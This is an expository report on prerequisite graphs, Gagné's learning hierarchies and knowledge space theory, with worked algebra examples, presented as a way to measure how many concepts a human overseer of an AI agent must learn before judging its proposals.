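# Prerequisite graphs and knowledge space theory as measures of explanatory distance

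## Why the number of missing prerequisites matters to an overseer

A prerequisite graph is a diagram of concepts or skills, with an arrow from each one to those that require it. Educational psychologists began drawing these diagrams around 1960 to plan lessons and to find out why some learners got stuck. Knowledge space theory, a branch of mathematical psychology from the 1980s, gave the diagrams an exact form. Together they offer a way to measure explanatory distance, which is the number of concepts or skills a person must still learn, in a workable order, before they can follow a given conclusion.

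The measure could be useful wherever someone has to judge a proposal they could not have worked out themselves. People are in that position when they oversee AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The overseer must approve, refuse or correct what the agent proposes.

In an invented case, a regional health board uses an AI agent to manage its screening programs, and the agent asks the board's chair, a retired head teacher, to approve ending a routine scan for people under forty. The scan detects 90 percent of the tumors it looks for and wrongly flags 5 percent of healthy people. Out of 100,000 people under forty, about 100 have a tumor. The scan would find 90 of them and wrongly flag 4,995 healthy people, so fewer than 2 in every 100 flagged people would have a tumor and the rest would face an unnecessary biopsy. The agent condenses all this into one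 line, saying that the positive predictive value is too low to offset the harm of follow-up procedures.

The chair knows how rare the disease is and what a detection rate means. She hasn't learned about conditional probability (the chance of one thing given another), the false-positive rate (the share of healthy people the test flags) or positive predictive value (the share of flagged people who are ill), so to her, the agent seems to want to abolish a test that works nine times out of ten.

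The overseer's explanatory distance from the conclusion is three missing prerequisites. Knowing this, she can see that her objection comes from a few unfamiliar ideas, and she can postpone the decision until she has learned them. The agent can start its explanation at conditional probability instead of rephrasing the last line. If she had been missing three hundred prerequisites, no rewording would have helped before the vote. She would have had to pass the decision to someone closer to the subject, refuse it, or knowingly sign on trust.

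People seem to guess the number of missing prerequisites badly when they haven't counted them. In the essay *Expecting Short Inferential Distances* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that explainers typically go back one step from their conclusion when they need to go back two or more. In his example, a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation will convince a physicist, who has learned from the history of science to give simplicity great weight. Other listeners hear only a mildly interesting remark, so they decide the biologist is arrogant, and the biologist decides they are stupid. Yudkowsky traced the habit to human prehistory, when people lived in bands of at most 200 and shared nearly all their background knowledge, so one step was almost always enough. This origin is conjecture, and the essay reports no experiment, but the observation about failed explanations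 doesn't depend on it. An explanation that skips steps may lead an overseer to refuse a sound proposal because it looks absurd, or to accept a summary that only seems to explain something.

The essay's readers took up the idea on the discussion site LessWrong, whose entry *Inferential Distance* defines the term as the number of steps or concepts a person needs to share before they can get a point across. This distance lies between two people and includes premises that the listener has heard of but does not accept. The rest of this report uses a narrower term, explanatory distance, which counts only what one person has yet to learn to understand one conclusion. The chair could learn all of it and still vote no, because she thinks 90 early diagnoses are worth 4,995 needless biopsies.

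### Gagné's learning hierarchies

Yudkowsky's essay gives no procedure for finding the missing steps, but one had existed since the early 1960s, when the American educational psychologist Robert Gagné was studying a self-teaching program on number series. Some learners could complete the program's final task, writing a formula for the sum of a series, and others could not. Gagné suspected that the program required skills along the way that it did not teach, though he recalled in *Learning Hierarchies* (1968) that he could have simply attributed the difference to intelligence.

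He found them by working backwards from the final task. He asked what a person would already have to be able to do to learn it from verbal instructions alone, with no practice. Then he asked the same question about each of those skills, and so on down, which gave him nine subordinate skills. The no-practice condition is demanding, and it fits an overseer rather well, because someone who reads an agent's justification gets an explanation but no exercises.

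Gagné then tested seven learners on the nine skills. Two had all nine but still could not do the final task. Two others lacked two skills, one lacked three, and two lacked four. He taught each learner the missing skills, explained the final task in words, and let them try it. Six of the seven succeeded on four number series they had not seen before. Learners who had one of the skills also had those below it. Gagné tested only seven people and describes no comparison group, so the result shows that the method can work but is little evidence of how often it does.

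In another of Gagné's studies, on adding positive and negative numbers, 73 percent of the learners who had acquired the skill directly below the final task also achieved the final task, compared with 9 percent of those who had not. However, quick learners may simply have picked up both the skill and the task, and Gagné called the method of analysis rather crude.

A student of Gagné's drew up a hierarchy for teaching fourth graders to forecast the weather from a chart. Each entry looked plausible, but the children worked through the lessons and learned little. Gagné thought the hierarchy failed because it listed things to know, when it should have listed things a person can do, such as reviewing systematically how each factor affects an air mass. He had no corrected hierarchy with which to test this explanation. If he was right, a glossary attached to an agent's proposal cannot replace a prerequisite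 map, because the chair could memorize the definition of a false-positive rate and still be unable to use one.

Checking a hierarchy turned out to be harder than drawing it. The mathematics educator E. Ray Phillips, in *The Development of Optimal Instructional Sequences*, describes the check that Gagné and his colleague Paradise used in 1961. For each pair of adjacent skills they sorted learners by which of the two they had passed. Only one result contradicts the hierarchy, namely a learner who passes the higher skill and fails the lower. The score for the pair is

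P = (passed both + failed both) / (passed both + failed both + passed only the higher)

and a pair needs at least 0.90 to count as valid.

Phillips and Kane, in *On Validating Learning Hierarchies*, showed that this score is weak evidence for a hierarchy. They built a hierarchy for whole-number addition and wrote two tests with the same items, one in the hierarchy's order and one in random order. They gave both tests to 111 children in grades 3 to 6, and the random order passed validation too. Phillips and Kane attributed this to earlier schooling, since children who have already studied every skill on a list will pass most of them, whatever the order. For example, suppose that 100 children take two unrelated tasks and 95 pass each, so that 90 pass both, 5 pass only the first and 5 pass only the second. P is then 90/95, or about 0.95, even though the two skills are unrelated.

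Kane (1971), in *Analyzing Learning Hierarchies Relative to Transfer Relationships Within Arithmetic*, ran seven validation procedures on one set of test answers about adding fractions and got seven orderings of the same 11 skills. The most rigorous check that Phillips lists is Richard White's 1973 proposal to teach the skills in every possible order, with a separate group for each order. Five skills would require 120 groups, and Gagné's nine would require 362,880. White accepted that for longer lists researchers would have to fall back on Gagné's design with better statistics. A prerequisite map is therefore a set of hypotheses about learning, and researchers have tested some maps much more rigorously than others.

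### Reading a prerequisite graph

In a lecture recorded by Florida State University, Gagné breaks down the skill of subtracting whole numbers of any size. The table lists six of the skills in his diagram and what each requires, which is enough to show how such a graph works.

| Skill | Direct prerequisites | Indirect prerequisites |
|---|---|---|
| A. Simple subtraction | none | none |
| B. Seeing when a problem calls for borrowing | A | none |
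| C. Taking a one-digit number from a two-digit number, with borrowing | A | none |
| D. Borrowing once, in any column | B, C | A |
| E. Borrowing twice, because of a zero | D | A, B, C |
| F. Subtracting whole numbers of any size | E | A, B, C, D |

Each skill is a node of the graph, and each entry in the middle column is an arrow, such as the one from A to B. A skill's direct prerequisites are one arrow back, and its indirect prerequisites are two or more arrows back, as A is from D. Knowledge space theory calls a skill an item, meaning one narrow type of problem or concept, and calls mastering one new item a step.

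Mathematicians call such a diagram a directed acyclic graph, which means that its connections are arrows and that following them never leads back to the starting point. A loop would mean that each of two skills had to be learned before the other, so no one could learn either. If two skills do depend on each other, the mapmaker has to merge them into one node.

A workable order puts every skill after all of its prerequisites. This graph allows two, because B and C can come in either order. A child who has mastered only A and B still has four skills to learn to reach F, and can learn them only in the order C, D, E, F.

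Individual learners won't always follow the diagram. Gagné notes that a bright student may learn B, C and D together, and that another may use a skill from a quite different subject. So he claims only that a hierarchy is the best bet for a group of learners when we know only which of the relevant skills they start with.

### Three meanings of "A comes before B"

An arrow from A to B can mean three different things. It can be a logical claim that the definition or proof of B uses A, or a psychological claim that people cannot in practice learn B without A. It can also mean only that a course teaches A first, perhaps because of habit or the timetable.

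Gagné's number series show that the three can differ. One of his nine skills was finding a numeral in a table by the letters of its row and column. Summing a series has no logical connection with tables, but the learners needed this skill because the exercise set the numbers out in a table. The program they were using did not teach it. A map drawn from definitions or from the lesson plan would therefore have missed this prerequisite.

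A prerequisite graph built from definitions can also include arrows that a learner does not need. Textbooks define positive predictive value as a conditional probability, so by that definition the health board's chair had three things to learn. But the tally of 100,000 people gives the same figure with multiplication and addition. If she can follow the tally, she does not need conditional probability for this decision, and her distance falls from three to two.

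Course order is even weaker evidence of a prerequisite. Gagné cites a 1967 experiment by Payne, Krathwohl and Gordon in which adults learned as much from a program with its topics scrambled as from one in sequence. Phillips, however, cites several studies in which learners who followed a hierarchy finished faster, made fewer errors and did better on complex problems, and adds that some of the studies that found no effect had faulty designs. A sensible order probably helps with complex material, but a topic isn't necessarily indispensable because a syllabus puts it first.

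An estimate for an overseer needs the psychological meaning of "prerequisite", since the question is what this person must learn. That meaning is also the hardest of the three to establish. Anyone can find definitions in a textbook and topic order in a syllabus, but identifying learning prerequisites requires teaching experiments, and the prerequisites may vary from person to person. Amornbunchornvej (2026), in *Interpretation, Learning, and Empathy as One Constraint*, builds that variation into a theoretical model. In it, A is a prerequisite of B only for a learner who cannot take in the unfamiliar part of B all at once, so a learner with a wider span of attention has fewer prerequisites. The model fits Gagné's remark about bright students, but so far it is supported only by worked examples, not experiments.

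### What an estimate needs

An overseer's distance from a conclusion is the number of items they still have to learn to reach it. Counting those items requires a map of everything that leads to the conclusion, with arrows that mean "people cannot learn this without that," and a record of which items the overseer has already mastered. Multiplying the count by the hours or practice attempts each new item takes gives an estimate of how long the overseer would need to close the gap.

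Gagné's experiment with the seven learners already contained three of these. The nine skills were the map, the test beforehand gave each learner's position, and the counts ran from zero to four. He could work out all three by hand because the map had only nine skills. A school mathematics course has hundreds of items, and there are far too many combinations a student might have mastered to list them without some rule about which ones can occur.

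## Knowledge states and learning spaces

The mathematician Jean-Paul Doignon and the mathematical psychologist Jean-Claude Falmagne (1985) described what a person knows about a subject as the set of all the problems that person can solve. They then looked for conditions that determine which sets can occur. For example, teachers don't expect a child to be able to subtract with borrowing but not without it, so a list of possible sets can omit that combination.

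In knowledge space theory, the domain, written Q, is the full set of items in a subject. Each item, such as solving a quadratic equation with integer coefficients, covers many particular problems, called instances, such as x² − x − 12 = 0. (Most test designers use "item" for the particular problem.) A person's knowledge state is the set of items that person has mastered. Heller (2023) points out in *Special issue on knowledge structures* that mastering an item is not the same as solving it on a given day, because people make careless errors and lucky guesses. An assessor therefore has to infer the state from the answers. A knowledge structure is the domain together with the collection of states that can occur. That collection always includes the empty set, for someone who has mastered no items, and Q itself, for someone who has mastered all of them.

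Doignon and Falmagne (2015), in *Knowledge Spaces and Learning Spaces*, prefer to describe what someone knows as a set of mastered items rather than a test score. They doubt that competence is a measurable quantity, and they find scores too coarse even if it is. The SAT, an American college admission test, reports multiples of 10 from 200 to 800, which allows only 61 results. They examined a set of 37 algebra items and found 217 knowledge states containing exactly 25 items, all of which a count of mastered items would treat as equal. Falmagne, Doignon and colleagues (1990), in *Introduction to Knowledge Spaces*, thought ability scores might be sensible for broad, long-term predictions, but an inefficient way to find out what someone knows now. An overseer needs the detailed description, because a score of 25 out of 37 doesn't show whether the decision depends on any of the 12 missing items.

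The 2015 survey illustrates the theory with ten items from Beginning Algebra, a subject covered by ALEKS. ALEKS is a commercial tutoring and assessment system built on the theory. Falmagne and his graduate students founded the company behind it in 1996, and McGraw-Hill Education bought the company in 2013, so Falmagne is not a neutral judge of how well the theory works in practice.

| Item | Type of problem |
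|---|---|
| a | Simplifying quotients of expressions with exponents |
| b | Multiplying two binomials |
| c | Plotting a point in the coordinate plane |
| d | Writing the equation of a line from its slope and one point |
| e | Solving an advanced word problem with a system of linear equations |
| f | Graphing a line from its equation |
| g | Multiplying a decimal by a whole number |
| h | Adding integers (introductory) |
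| i | Filling the blank in a pair of equivalent fractions |
| j | Graphing integer functions |

Ten items have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 subsets, but only 34 of them are knowledge states in this structure. The only states with a single item are {c}, {g} and {i}, so every learner begins with one of those three. The set {e} is not a state, because anyone who can solve e, the advanced word problem, can also solve the other nine items.

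### The two axioms of a learning space

A knowledge structure can be almost any collection of sets, but most of these collections make no sense as descriptions of learning. Doignon and Falmagne call a structure a learning space if it satisfies two axioms, learning smoothness and learning consistency.

Learning smoothness means that a person can get from any state to any larger one by mastering one item at a time. In symbols, if K and L are states and K ⊂ L, there is a chain of states

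K = K₀ ⊂ K₁ ⊂ … ⊂ Kₚ = L

in which each state has exactly one more item than the state before it. The number of steps, p, is then the number of items that are in L but not in K. Smoothness is what makes it legitimate to measure distance by counting missing items, since it rules out any stage at which a person must master two items at once or make a detour through items outside L.

The following structure on the items a, b, c and d breaks smoothness:

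∅, {c}, {d}, {c, d}, {a, b, c}, {a, b, d}, {a, b, c, d}

A learner in state {c} can reach {a, b, c} only by mastering a and b at the same time, because neither {a, c} nor {b, c} is a state.

Learning consistency means knowing more never prevents a person from learning something new. In symbols, if K ⊂ L and K ∪ {q} is a state, then L ∪ {q} is also a state. In the algebra example, a complete beginner can learn to plot a point, so someone who has mastered g, h and i can learn it too. If the axiom holds, an agent that teaches its overseer something irrelevant wastes her time but never moves her further from the conclusion.

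A three-item structure from Falmagne (2008), in *Projections of a Learning Space*, breaks consistency:

∅, {a}, {b}, {c}, {a, b}, {a, c}, {a, b, c}

A beginner can learn c immediately, but a learner who has mastered only b must learn a first, because {b, c} is not a state.

Together the two axioms imply that the states are closed under union, which means that the items of any two states, put together, also form a state. In the algebra example, suppose one learner is in state {h, i} and another is in {c, g}. By smoothness, the second learner's knowledge can be built up one item at a time, here c and then g. A beginner can learn c, so by consistency the first learner can also learn c and reach {c, h, i}. Someone in state {c} can learn g, so by consistency the first learner can then learn g and reach {c, g, h, i}. The same argument works for any two states.

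Falmagne and colleagues also defended closure under union directly. They pointed out that if a group of people talk for long enough, one of them may end up knowing everything that any of them knew. They argued that a structure should include a state for that person in case this happens, but did not claim that it will.

The theory began in 1985 with closure under union. Doignon and Falmagne later added well-gradedness, which requires that any two states differing in n items be connected by n single-item changes, each of which produces a state. Neither condition was obviously a sound assumption about learning, so around 2002 Falmagne proposed smoothness and consistency instead. Eric Cosyn and Hasan Uzun then proved that learning spaces are exactly the well-graded structures closed under union.

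Learning spaces are also known in mathematics as antimatroids. An antimatroid is a finite collection of sets, closed under union, in which every nonempty set contains some item whose removal leaves another set in the collection. Mathematicians had been studying antimatroids since about 1980 for reasons unrelated to teaching, so someone building a learning space can present the two axioms to teachers as plain claims about students and use existing mathematics for the computation.

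### Alternative prerequisites

The prerequisite graphs that Gagné drew correspond to a special kind of learning space. A theorem published by the mathematician Garrett Birkhoff in 1937 identifies it. Suppose that a collection of states is closed under union and also under intersection, so that the items any two states have in common form a state as well. Then exactly one prerequisite relation matches that collection, and every prerequisite relation matches exactly one such collection. Two rules convert one into the other:

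- q is a prerequisite of r exactly when every state that contains r also contains q.
- A set is a state exactly when it contains all the prerequisites of every item in it.

Gagné's subtraction hierarchy has six skills, A to F, and is small enough to convert by hand. Under the second rule, eight of the 64 subsets are states: ∅, {A}, {A, B}, {A, C}, {A, B, C}, {A, B, C, D}, {A, B, C, D, E} and the full set. The intersection of {A, B} and {A, C} is {A}, which is also a state, as closure under intersection requires.

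Doignon and Falmagne see no good pedagogical reason for closure under intersection. This closure would require every item to have one fixed set of prerequisites, and Falmagne and colleagues gave a counterexample. A student who can solve three linear equations in three unknowns may know about determinants, how to invert a matrix, how to add and subtract equations to eliminate unknowns, or any combination of the three. The correct solution alone does not show which.

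The algebra example also has alternative routes. Both {g, h} and {h, i} are states but {h} is not, so learners reach integer addition through either decimals or fractions. A plain graph can't represent "either", so it distorts the structure however the arrows are drawn. If we draw arrows only for prerequisites that nobody can avoid, h has no prerequisites, and the graph of all ten items allows 43 states, nine more than the real structure. One of the nine is {c, d, g, h, i, j}, in which a person can write the equation of a line without having learned a, b or f. If we instead draw an arrow from every item on any route, both g and i become compulsory for h, which removes the real states {g, h} and {h, i}. An overseer's distance can therefore be too short in the sparse graph and too long in the dense one.

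Knowledge space theory uses atoms to solve the problem. An atom of an item is a state that contains the item and has no smaller state inside it that also contains the item. If an item has several atoms, learners can reach it by different routes.

| Item | Atoms | What a learner needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| a | {a, g, h, i} | g, h and i |
| b | {b, g, h, i} | g, h and i |
| c | {c} | nothing |
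| d | three sets: all ten items except a and e, all except b and e, and all except e and f | c, g, h, i and j, plus any two of a, b and f |
| e | {a, b, c, d, e, f, g, h, i, j} | all nine other items |
| f | {c, f, g, h, i, j}, {a, b, c, f, g, h, i} | c, g, h and i, plus either j or both a and b |
| g | {g} | nothing |
| h | {h, i}, {g, h} | either g or i |
| i | {i} | nothing |
| j | {c, g, h, i, j} | c, g, h and i |

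A surmise function is the formal version of this table. It assigns to each item q a list of sets, called clauses, which have to satisfy three conditions:

- Every clause for q contains q.
- If a clause for q contains another item, it also contains a whole clause for that item, so that no prerequisite of a prerequisite is missing.
- No clause for q contains a smaller clause for q.

A set of items is a state exactly when it contains at least one whole clause for each of its items. For example, {c, h, i} is a state because it contains the clauses {c} for c, {h, i} for h and {i} for i. The set {c, h} is not a state because it contains neither clause for h.

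In 1985, Doignon and Falmagne generalized Birkhoff's theorem by proving that, for a finite domain, every structure closed under union corresponds to exactly one surmise function, whose clauses are the structure's atoms. They described these structures as AND/OR graphs, in which an item may require all of several others or any one of them. Such a structure is a learning space if no set is an atom of two different items, and the structure in the table meets this condition.

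Atoms also save space, because every state is a union of atoms. The 14 atoms in the table are enough to rebuild all 34 states, and the saving can be much larger in a large structure.

### What a person can learn next

A learner in the state {c, g, h, i, j} can plot points, multiply decimals, add integers, work with equivalent fractions and graph integer functions. Adding a, b or f to this state gives another state, but adding d or e does not. The set {a, b, f} is the state's outer fringe, the items that the learner can learn next.

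The inner fringe contains the items that can be removed from a state to leave another state. Here it is {j}, so graphing integer functions must have been the last item this person learned. In symbols, the two fringes of a state K are

outer fringe of K = all items q outside K for which K ∪ {q} is a state

inner fringe of K = all items q in K for which K \ {q} is a state

The Fringe Theorem states that the two fringes of a state in a learning space together uniquely identify it. In the algebra example, no other state has both the inner fringe {j} and the outer fringe {a, b, f}.

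The proof needs only well-gradedness. Suppose two different states K and L had the same fringes. A shortest path of states leads from K to L, and each step adds or removes one item, bringing the state closer to L. If the first step adds an item, that item belongs to L and lies in K's outer fringe. But this is also L's outer fringe, which contains only items outside L. If the first step removes an item, that item is not in L but lies in K's inner fringe. This is also L's inner fringe, which contains only items in L. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so two different states can't have the same fringes.

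In the example, the two fringes contain four items and the state contains five, so the theorem hardly shortens the description. For a state with hundreds of items, the fringes may give a much shorter description without losing information. The outer fringe is more useful to an overseer because it shows where an explanation can begin. If an agent's proposal depends on writing the equation of a line (item d), this person is not ready for that explanation. The agent would have to start with a, b or f, and teach two of them before reaching d.

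### The size of real structures

Knowledge states make up about 3 percent of the subsets in the ten-item example, and the proportion falls steeply as the domain grows. Doignon and Falmagne report that the structure on 37 Beginning Algebra items has 4,615 states. Since 37 items have about 137 billion subsets, about one subset in 30 million is a state.

Even so, the number of states becomes unmanageable. The full Beginning Algebra domain has about 650 items, and Doignon and Falmagne put the number of its states at many millions. Falmagne, Cosyn and colleagues give 10⁷ as the typical order of magnitude for a school subject. Another structure, with 314 items, has about 10²³ states. A structure with more items need not have more states, because the count also depends on how many dependencies the people who built the structure have found. With no dependencies, 314 items would give about 10⁹⁴ states.

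Projecting a learning space onto a subset of its items means removing all other items from each state. Falmagne proved that the result is always a learning space. The ten-item example is a small projection of the full algebra domain. An overseer could use a projection to isolate the part of a large learning space that bears on one decision.

However, a projection can hide items that a learner must master first. One example in the 2015 survey is a learning space with the states ∅, {a}, {b}, {a, b}, {a, d}, {a, b, d}, {a, c, d} and {a, b, c, d}, in which nobody can learn d without a. Its projection onto c and d has only the states ∅, {d} and {c, d}, so d looks like something a beginner can learn immediately. Similarly, one step in the ten-item example may stand for several steps in the full course. An estimate of explanatory distance is only meaningful if it is accompanied by a list of the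 items in the map.

### Do people learn in the way the axioms require?

Doignon and Falmagne justify their axioms on pedagogical grounds rather than by experiment. Their informal reason for consistency is that an advanced student should have less trouble with a new item than a less competent student. The axiom is weaker than this, because it concerns only whether a person can learn the item next and ignores how long that takes. An expert whose old habits slow her down does not violate it, but someone who could have learned an item last year and now has to learn something else first would.

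A knowledge state lists only what a person has mastered, so it cannot represent a false belief. The health board's chair believes that the scan is right nine times out of ten. Another person might lack exactly the same items but have no opinion about the scan. The theory puts both at the same distance from the agent's conclusion, although the chair may first have to give up her belief. If that belief prevented her from mastering an item, rather than just delaying her, the structure would be inaccurate for her.

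Falmagne and colleagues conceded that closure under union may fail in some applications, but thought that the main lines of the theory would survive. Because the axioms of smoothness and consistency together imply closure under union, at least one of them must fail wherever closure fails.

Another objection to smoothness is that people may have to learn some items together. Falmagne and colleagues address the simplest case, in which two items belong to exactly the same states, by calling them a single notion and treating them as one item. In the structure above that violates smoothness, a and b always appear together, and merging them turns the structure into a learning space.

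Merging doesn't always work. The 2015 survey includes a five-item structure, closed under union, in which a beginner can learn b only together with d or with both c and e, while someone who knows a can also learn b together with c alone. Since b has no fixed partner, there is no pair to merge. Force and mass in elementary physics might behave a little like this, because textbooks often explain each using the other, but only teaching experiments could show whether students have to grasp them at the same time. If many items in a subject came in such clusters, counting single steps would be a misleading measure of the work involved.

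The inferences the theory supports can also differ from those an overseer needs. Falmagne and colleagues originally drew an arrow from q to t when a correct answer to t lets an assessor surmise that the person can also answer q. That inference may have nothing to do with learning. In their example, a student who can name five of the nine US Supreme Court justices can most likely name the vice president. An assessor can therefore skip the question about the vice president, but nobody has to learn the vice president's name to learn the names of the justices.

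Some of the routes in the algebra table look similar. One route to graphing a line goes through exponents and binomials, which a person hardly needs to draw a line. Perhaps students who have reached those topics have usually learned graphing as well. A structure built to predict answers can therefore be excellent for testing and still include items that an overseer could skip. It may mix psychological prerequisites with the order in which courses teach topics.

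### Skills behind the items

By design, the original theory does not specify what happens in a person's mind. Later work added the skills underlying the problems, which Heller calls a skill- or competence-based extension. Falmagne and colleagues had already sketched the idea in 1990. They define a competency as a set of skills sufficient to solve a problem, and a problem may have several competencies. A person's knowledge state then contains exactly the problems for which the person has every skill in at least one competency. This allows for alternative solution methods, because determinants and matrix inversion can belong to different competencies for the same problem.

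The extension also shows how counting items can mislead. Falmagne and colleagues assigned six hypothetical skills to five school mathematics problems. Under their assignment, a person can have two of the skills and still solve none of the problems, and then gain one particular skill that makes three of them solvable at once. The structure contains a path that adds those three problems one at a time, so smoothness holds, but this learner doesn't have to take it. If an overseer's missing items all depend on the same missing skill, an item count will overstate how much she has to learn.

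Skills don't automatically produce a learning space, either. *A note on knowledge structures delineated by fuzzy skill multimaps* (2021) allows people to have skills to different degrees, and studies which assignments of skills to items guarantee that the resulting structure is a learning space. Stefanutti and Albert, in *Skill Assessment in Problem Solving*, extend the theory to simulated training environments, where a skill is the ability to carry out a given sequence of operations. Heller describes a generalization to items with more than two levels of response, which allows partial credit. This would help describe an overseer who roughly understands what a false-positive rate is but can't yet calculate with one, since the basic theory has to count that item as either mastered or missing.

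None of these extensions deals with the possibility that the map is wrong. *The Computational Assessment Stack* (2026), a proposal for redesigning educational testing around AI, accepts that ALEKS has shown that formal skill structures can work at scale, but criticizes them for being bespoke, treating different ways of dividing up a subject as mutually exclusive, and ignoring uncertainty about the map. A tutoring system can tolerate some of these flaws, because a student who fails the next item exposes the error and the system can offer a different item. An overseer who uses the map only once, to decide whether she is close enough to a conclusion to judge it, may never discover that the map was missing a prerequisite.

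## Counting the steps to a target concept

If the overseer has an accurate map and knows her own knowledge state, she can find her distance from a target on a plain prerequisite graph by counting the target and every direct or indirect prerequisite she has not mastered. When there are alternative routes, she needs only one, so her distance is the number of unmastered items on the shortest. The health board's chair had one route of three items and another of two, so her distance was two.

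### A formula for the fewest steps

Each atom of an item q contains q and everything a learner needs on one route to it. To find the fewest steps from a knowledge state K to q, take each atom in turn, count its items that are missing from K, and keep the smallest number:

fewest steps from K to q = the minimum of |A \ K| over all atoms A of q

Here |A \ K| means the number of items that are in A but not in K.

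The first half of the proof shows that a learner can reach q in this many steps. Let A be an atom of q. States are closed under union, so K ∪ A is a state. By learning smoothness, a chain of states leads from K to K ∪ A, adding one item at a time, so it has |A \ K| steps.

The second half shows that she can't do it in fewer steps. If she forgets nothing, she ends in some state L that contains q and all of K. If a smaller state inside L also contains q, we can move to that state, and repeat until no smaller one exists. The last state is an atom A of q. Since A lies inside L, she must have learned every item of A that was missing from K, which took at least |A \ K| steps.

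The formula follows from the theory's axioms and is not an established measure of oversight. Its one-step case is well known. *A Data-Based Simulation Study of Reliability for an Adaptive Assessment* (Doble, Matayoshi and colleagues, 2019) cites a 1997 theorem by Cord Hockemeyer, which states that an item is in the outer fringe exactly when one of its atoms contains no other item missing from the learner's knowledge state.

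Learning one new item lowers the count by one or leaves it unchanged, because the item can remove at most one entry from each atom's list of missing items. If one person has mastered every item that another has, the first is never further from any target than the second.

### Working the count on ten algebra items

In the ten-item algebra example, item f is graphing a line from its equation. It has two atoms, one that includes j (graphing integer functions) and one that includes both a (quotients with exponents) and b (multiplying two binomials). The table gives the number of steps to f from three different states.

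| Starting state | Missing on the route through j | Missing on the route through a and b | Fewest steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| {c, g} | h, i, j, f | h, i, a, b, f | 4 |
| {a, b, g, h, i} | c, j, f | c, f | 2 |
| {a, g, h, i} | c, j, f | c, b, f | 3 |

The first learner should go through j. The second already knows the other concepts on the other route and needs only to learn to plot a point before attempting f.

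Item d, writing the equation of a line, has three atoms. For a learner in state {c, g, h, i, j}, the missing items in each atom are d itself and two of a, b and f, so d is three steps away whichever pair the learner chooses.

A learner who picks topics freely may take many more steps than the minimum. Starting from {c, g}, she could master h, i, a, b, j and d before f, which makes seven steps instead of four. An agent that knows the map could keep her to four by choosing the topics for her.

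Many decisions depend on several items at once, and learning those items together can take fewer steps than the sum of their separate counts. From {a, b, g, h, i}, f and j are each two steps away, but learning both takes only three steps because both require the missing item c. Each way of choosing one atom per target gives a pooled set of items, and the distance to the targets is the smallest number of pooled items missing from K over all the choices.

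### Total, depth and the number of orders

A teacher can also count the levels of prerequisites below a target, called its depth, and the workable orders that lead to it. These numbers can differ greatly between two courses that require the same amount of learning. In the table, one invented course is a single chain of seven items, and the other has a target with six unrelated prerequisites.

| | Chain of seven items | Target with six unrelated prerequisites |
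|---|---|---|
| Steps to the target | 7 | 7 |
| Depth | 7 | 2 |
| Workable orders | 1 | 720 |

The total measures how much one person has to learn, while depth measures how many stages must follow one another. A school that teaches several topics side by side can use depth to work out how early the target could appear in the timetable. An overseer studying alone still has seven items to learn, however shallow the map is. A board could divide the six unrelated items among its members, but then no single member could follow the conclusion.

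The number of orders in which items can be learned shows how much freedom a teacher has. A student who gets stuck on the third item of a single chain can go no further, but in a course that allows other orders, the student may be able to work on something else and come back. In the ten-item algebra example, there are 496 paths through the 34 states from knowing nothing to knowing everything, each of which Doignon and Falmagne call a learning string. Ten items with no dependencies could be learned in 3,628,800 orders.

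Doble and colleagues, who all worked for the owner of ALEKS, introduced a measure of depth relative to what a particular student knows. An unavoidable prerequisite of a target is an item that belongs to every atom of the target. The first outer layer of a student's state contains each missing item whose unavoidable prerequisites the student has already mastered. The second layer contains the remaining items that would meet the same condition if the student had also mastered the first layer, and so on outwards. The inner layers go the other way, beginning with the mastered items that are not unavoidable prerequisites of any other mastered item.

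Layers and steps give different answers when an item has alternative routes. The next table starts from the state {c, g, h, i}.

| Missing item | Outer layer | Fewest steps | What the learner must master |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | a |
| b | 1 | 1 | b |
| j | 1 | 1 | j |
| f | 1 | 2 | j, f |
| d | 2 | 4 | j, two of a, b and f, then d |
| e | 3 | 6 | all six missing items |

Item f lies in the first layer although the learner can't start on it yet. She must first learn either j or both a and b, so no single one of the three is required, but she can't skip them all. An item in the first layer can be even further away. From {c, g, h, i, j}, item d also lies in the first layer but is three steps away.

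Doble and colleagues proved that the outer fringe always lies inside the first outer layer, and that the two are identical when every item has just one atom. An item's layer number never exceeds its step count, because an item in the fifth layer, for example, has a chain of at least four missing prerequisites that every route includes. But the layer number can be far lower than the step count. The ALEKS college placement course has 314 items, and most of its knowledge states have only 18 to 20 layers, inner and outer combined, so an average layer holds about 16 items. An overseer five layers from a conclusion might therefore need to learn five things or several dozen.

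### How often students answer correctly in each layer

*A practical perspective on knowledge space theory* (Cosyn, Uzun and colleagues, 2021) reports how students performed on the items in each layer. The data cover about 2.8 million placement assessments but come from ALEKS's owner. Each assessment includes one extra problem, which the software picks at random and ignores when it works out the student's knowledge state. The results are based on students' answers to these extra problems.

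Almost nobody answered correctly in the outermost layers. The proportion of correct answers began to rise at around the eighth outer layer and reached about 0.27 in the first. It then jumped to about 0.7 in the first inner layer and kept rising further in. These figures exclude about 17 percent of the items, which the assessment could not classify either way and which students answered correctly 45 percent of the time. Most of these items were in the first outer layer, so including them would have raised the 0.27.

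The jump at the boundary is good evidence that the assessment separates what students can do from what they can't. The slope across the outer layers is harder to interpret because students may partly understand items just beyond their state, or the assessment may have misclassified some items they had already mastered. Such misclassifications are more likely near the boundary. Cosyn and colleagues accept that errors in the knowledge structure and noise in the answers could explain part of the pattern. Lucky guesses probably explain little of it, because most ALEKS questions require an open answer.

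The curve therefore doesn't show that people who truly lack one prerequisite will solve the problem a quarter of the time. It is also a poor guide to step counts, since the first layer can mix items one step away with items two or three steps away. It records what students could answer on the day, but an overseer wants to know how much study she needs.

Cosyn and colleagues also counted how often students chose "I don't know". In the outer layers of a college algebra course, the proportion rose to about 0.8, but students taking the placement test chose it much less often. The researchers suggest these students felt pressure to attempt an answer because a higher score could put them in a more advanced course. An overseer who wants to appear competent may be similarly reluctant to admit how far she is from a conclusion.

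### Why the shortest route can be hard to find

If the mapmakers have listed every atom of a target, a computer can apply the formula by going down the list, but the list can be very long. Suppose a target requires 20 topics and a learner can prepare for each topic in either of two ways, with no overlap between them. Twenty short rules describe all the choices, yet the target has 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 atoms, so mapmakers have good reason to store the rules instead. In the algebra example, one such rule would be that anyone who lacks both g and i also lacks h. *A representation of antimatroids by Horn rules* (2015) studies this kind of storage for educational software.

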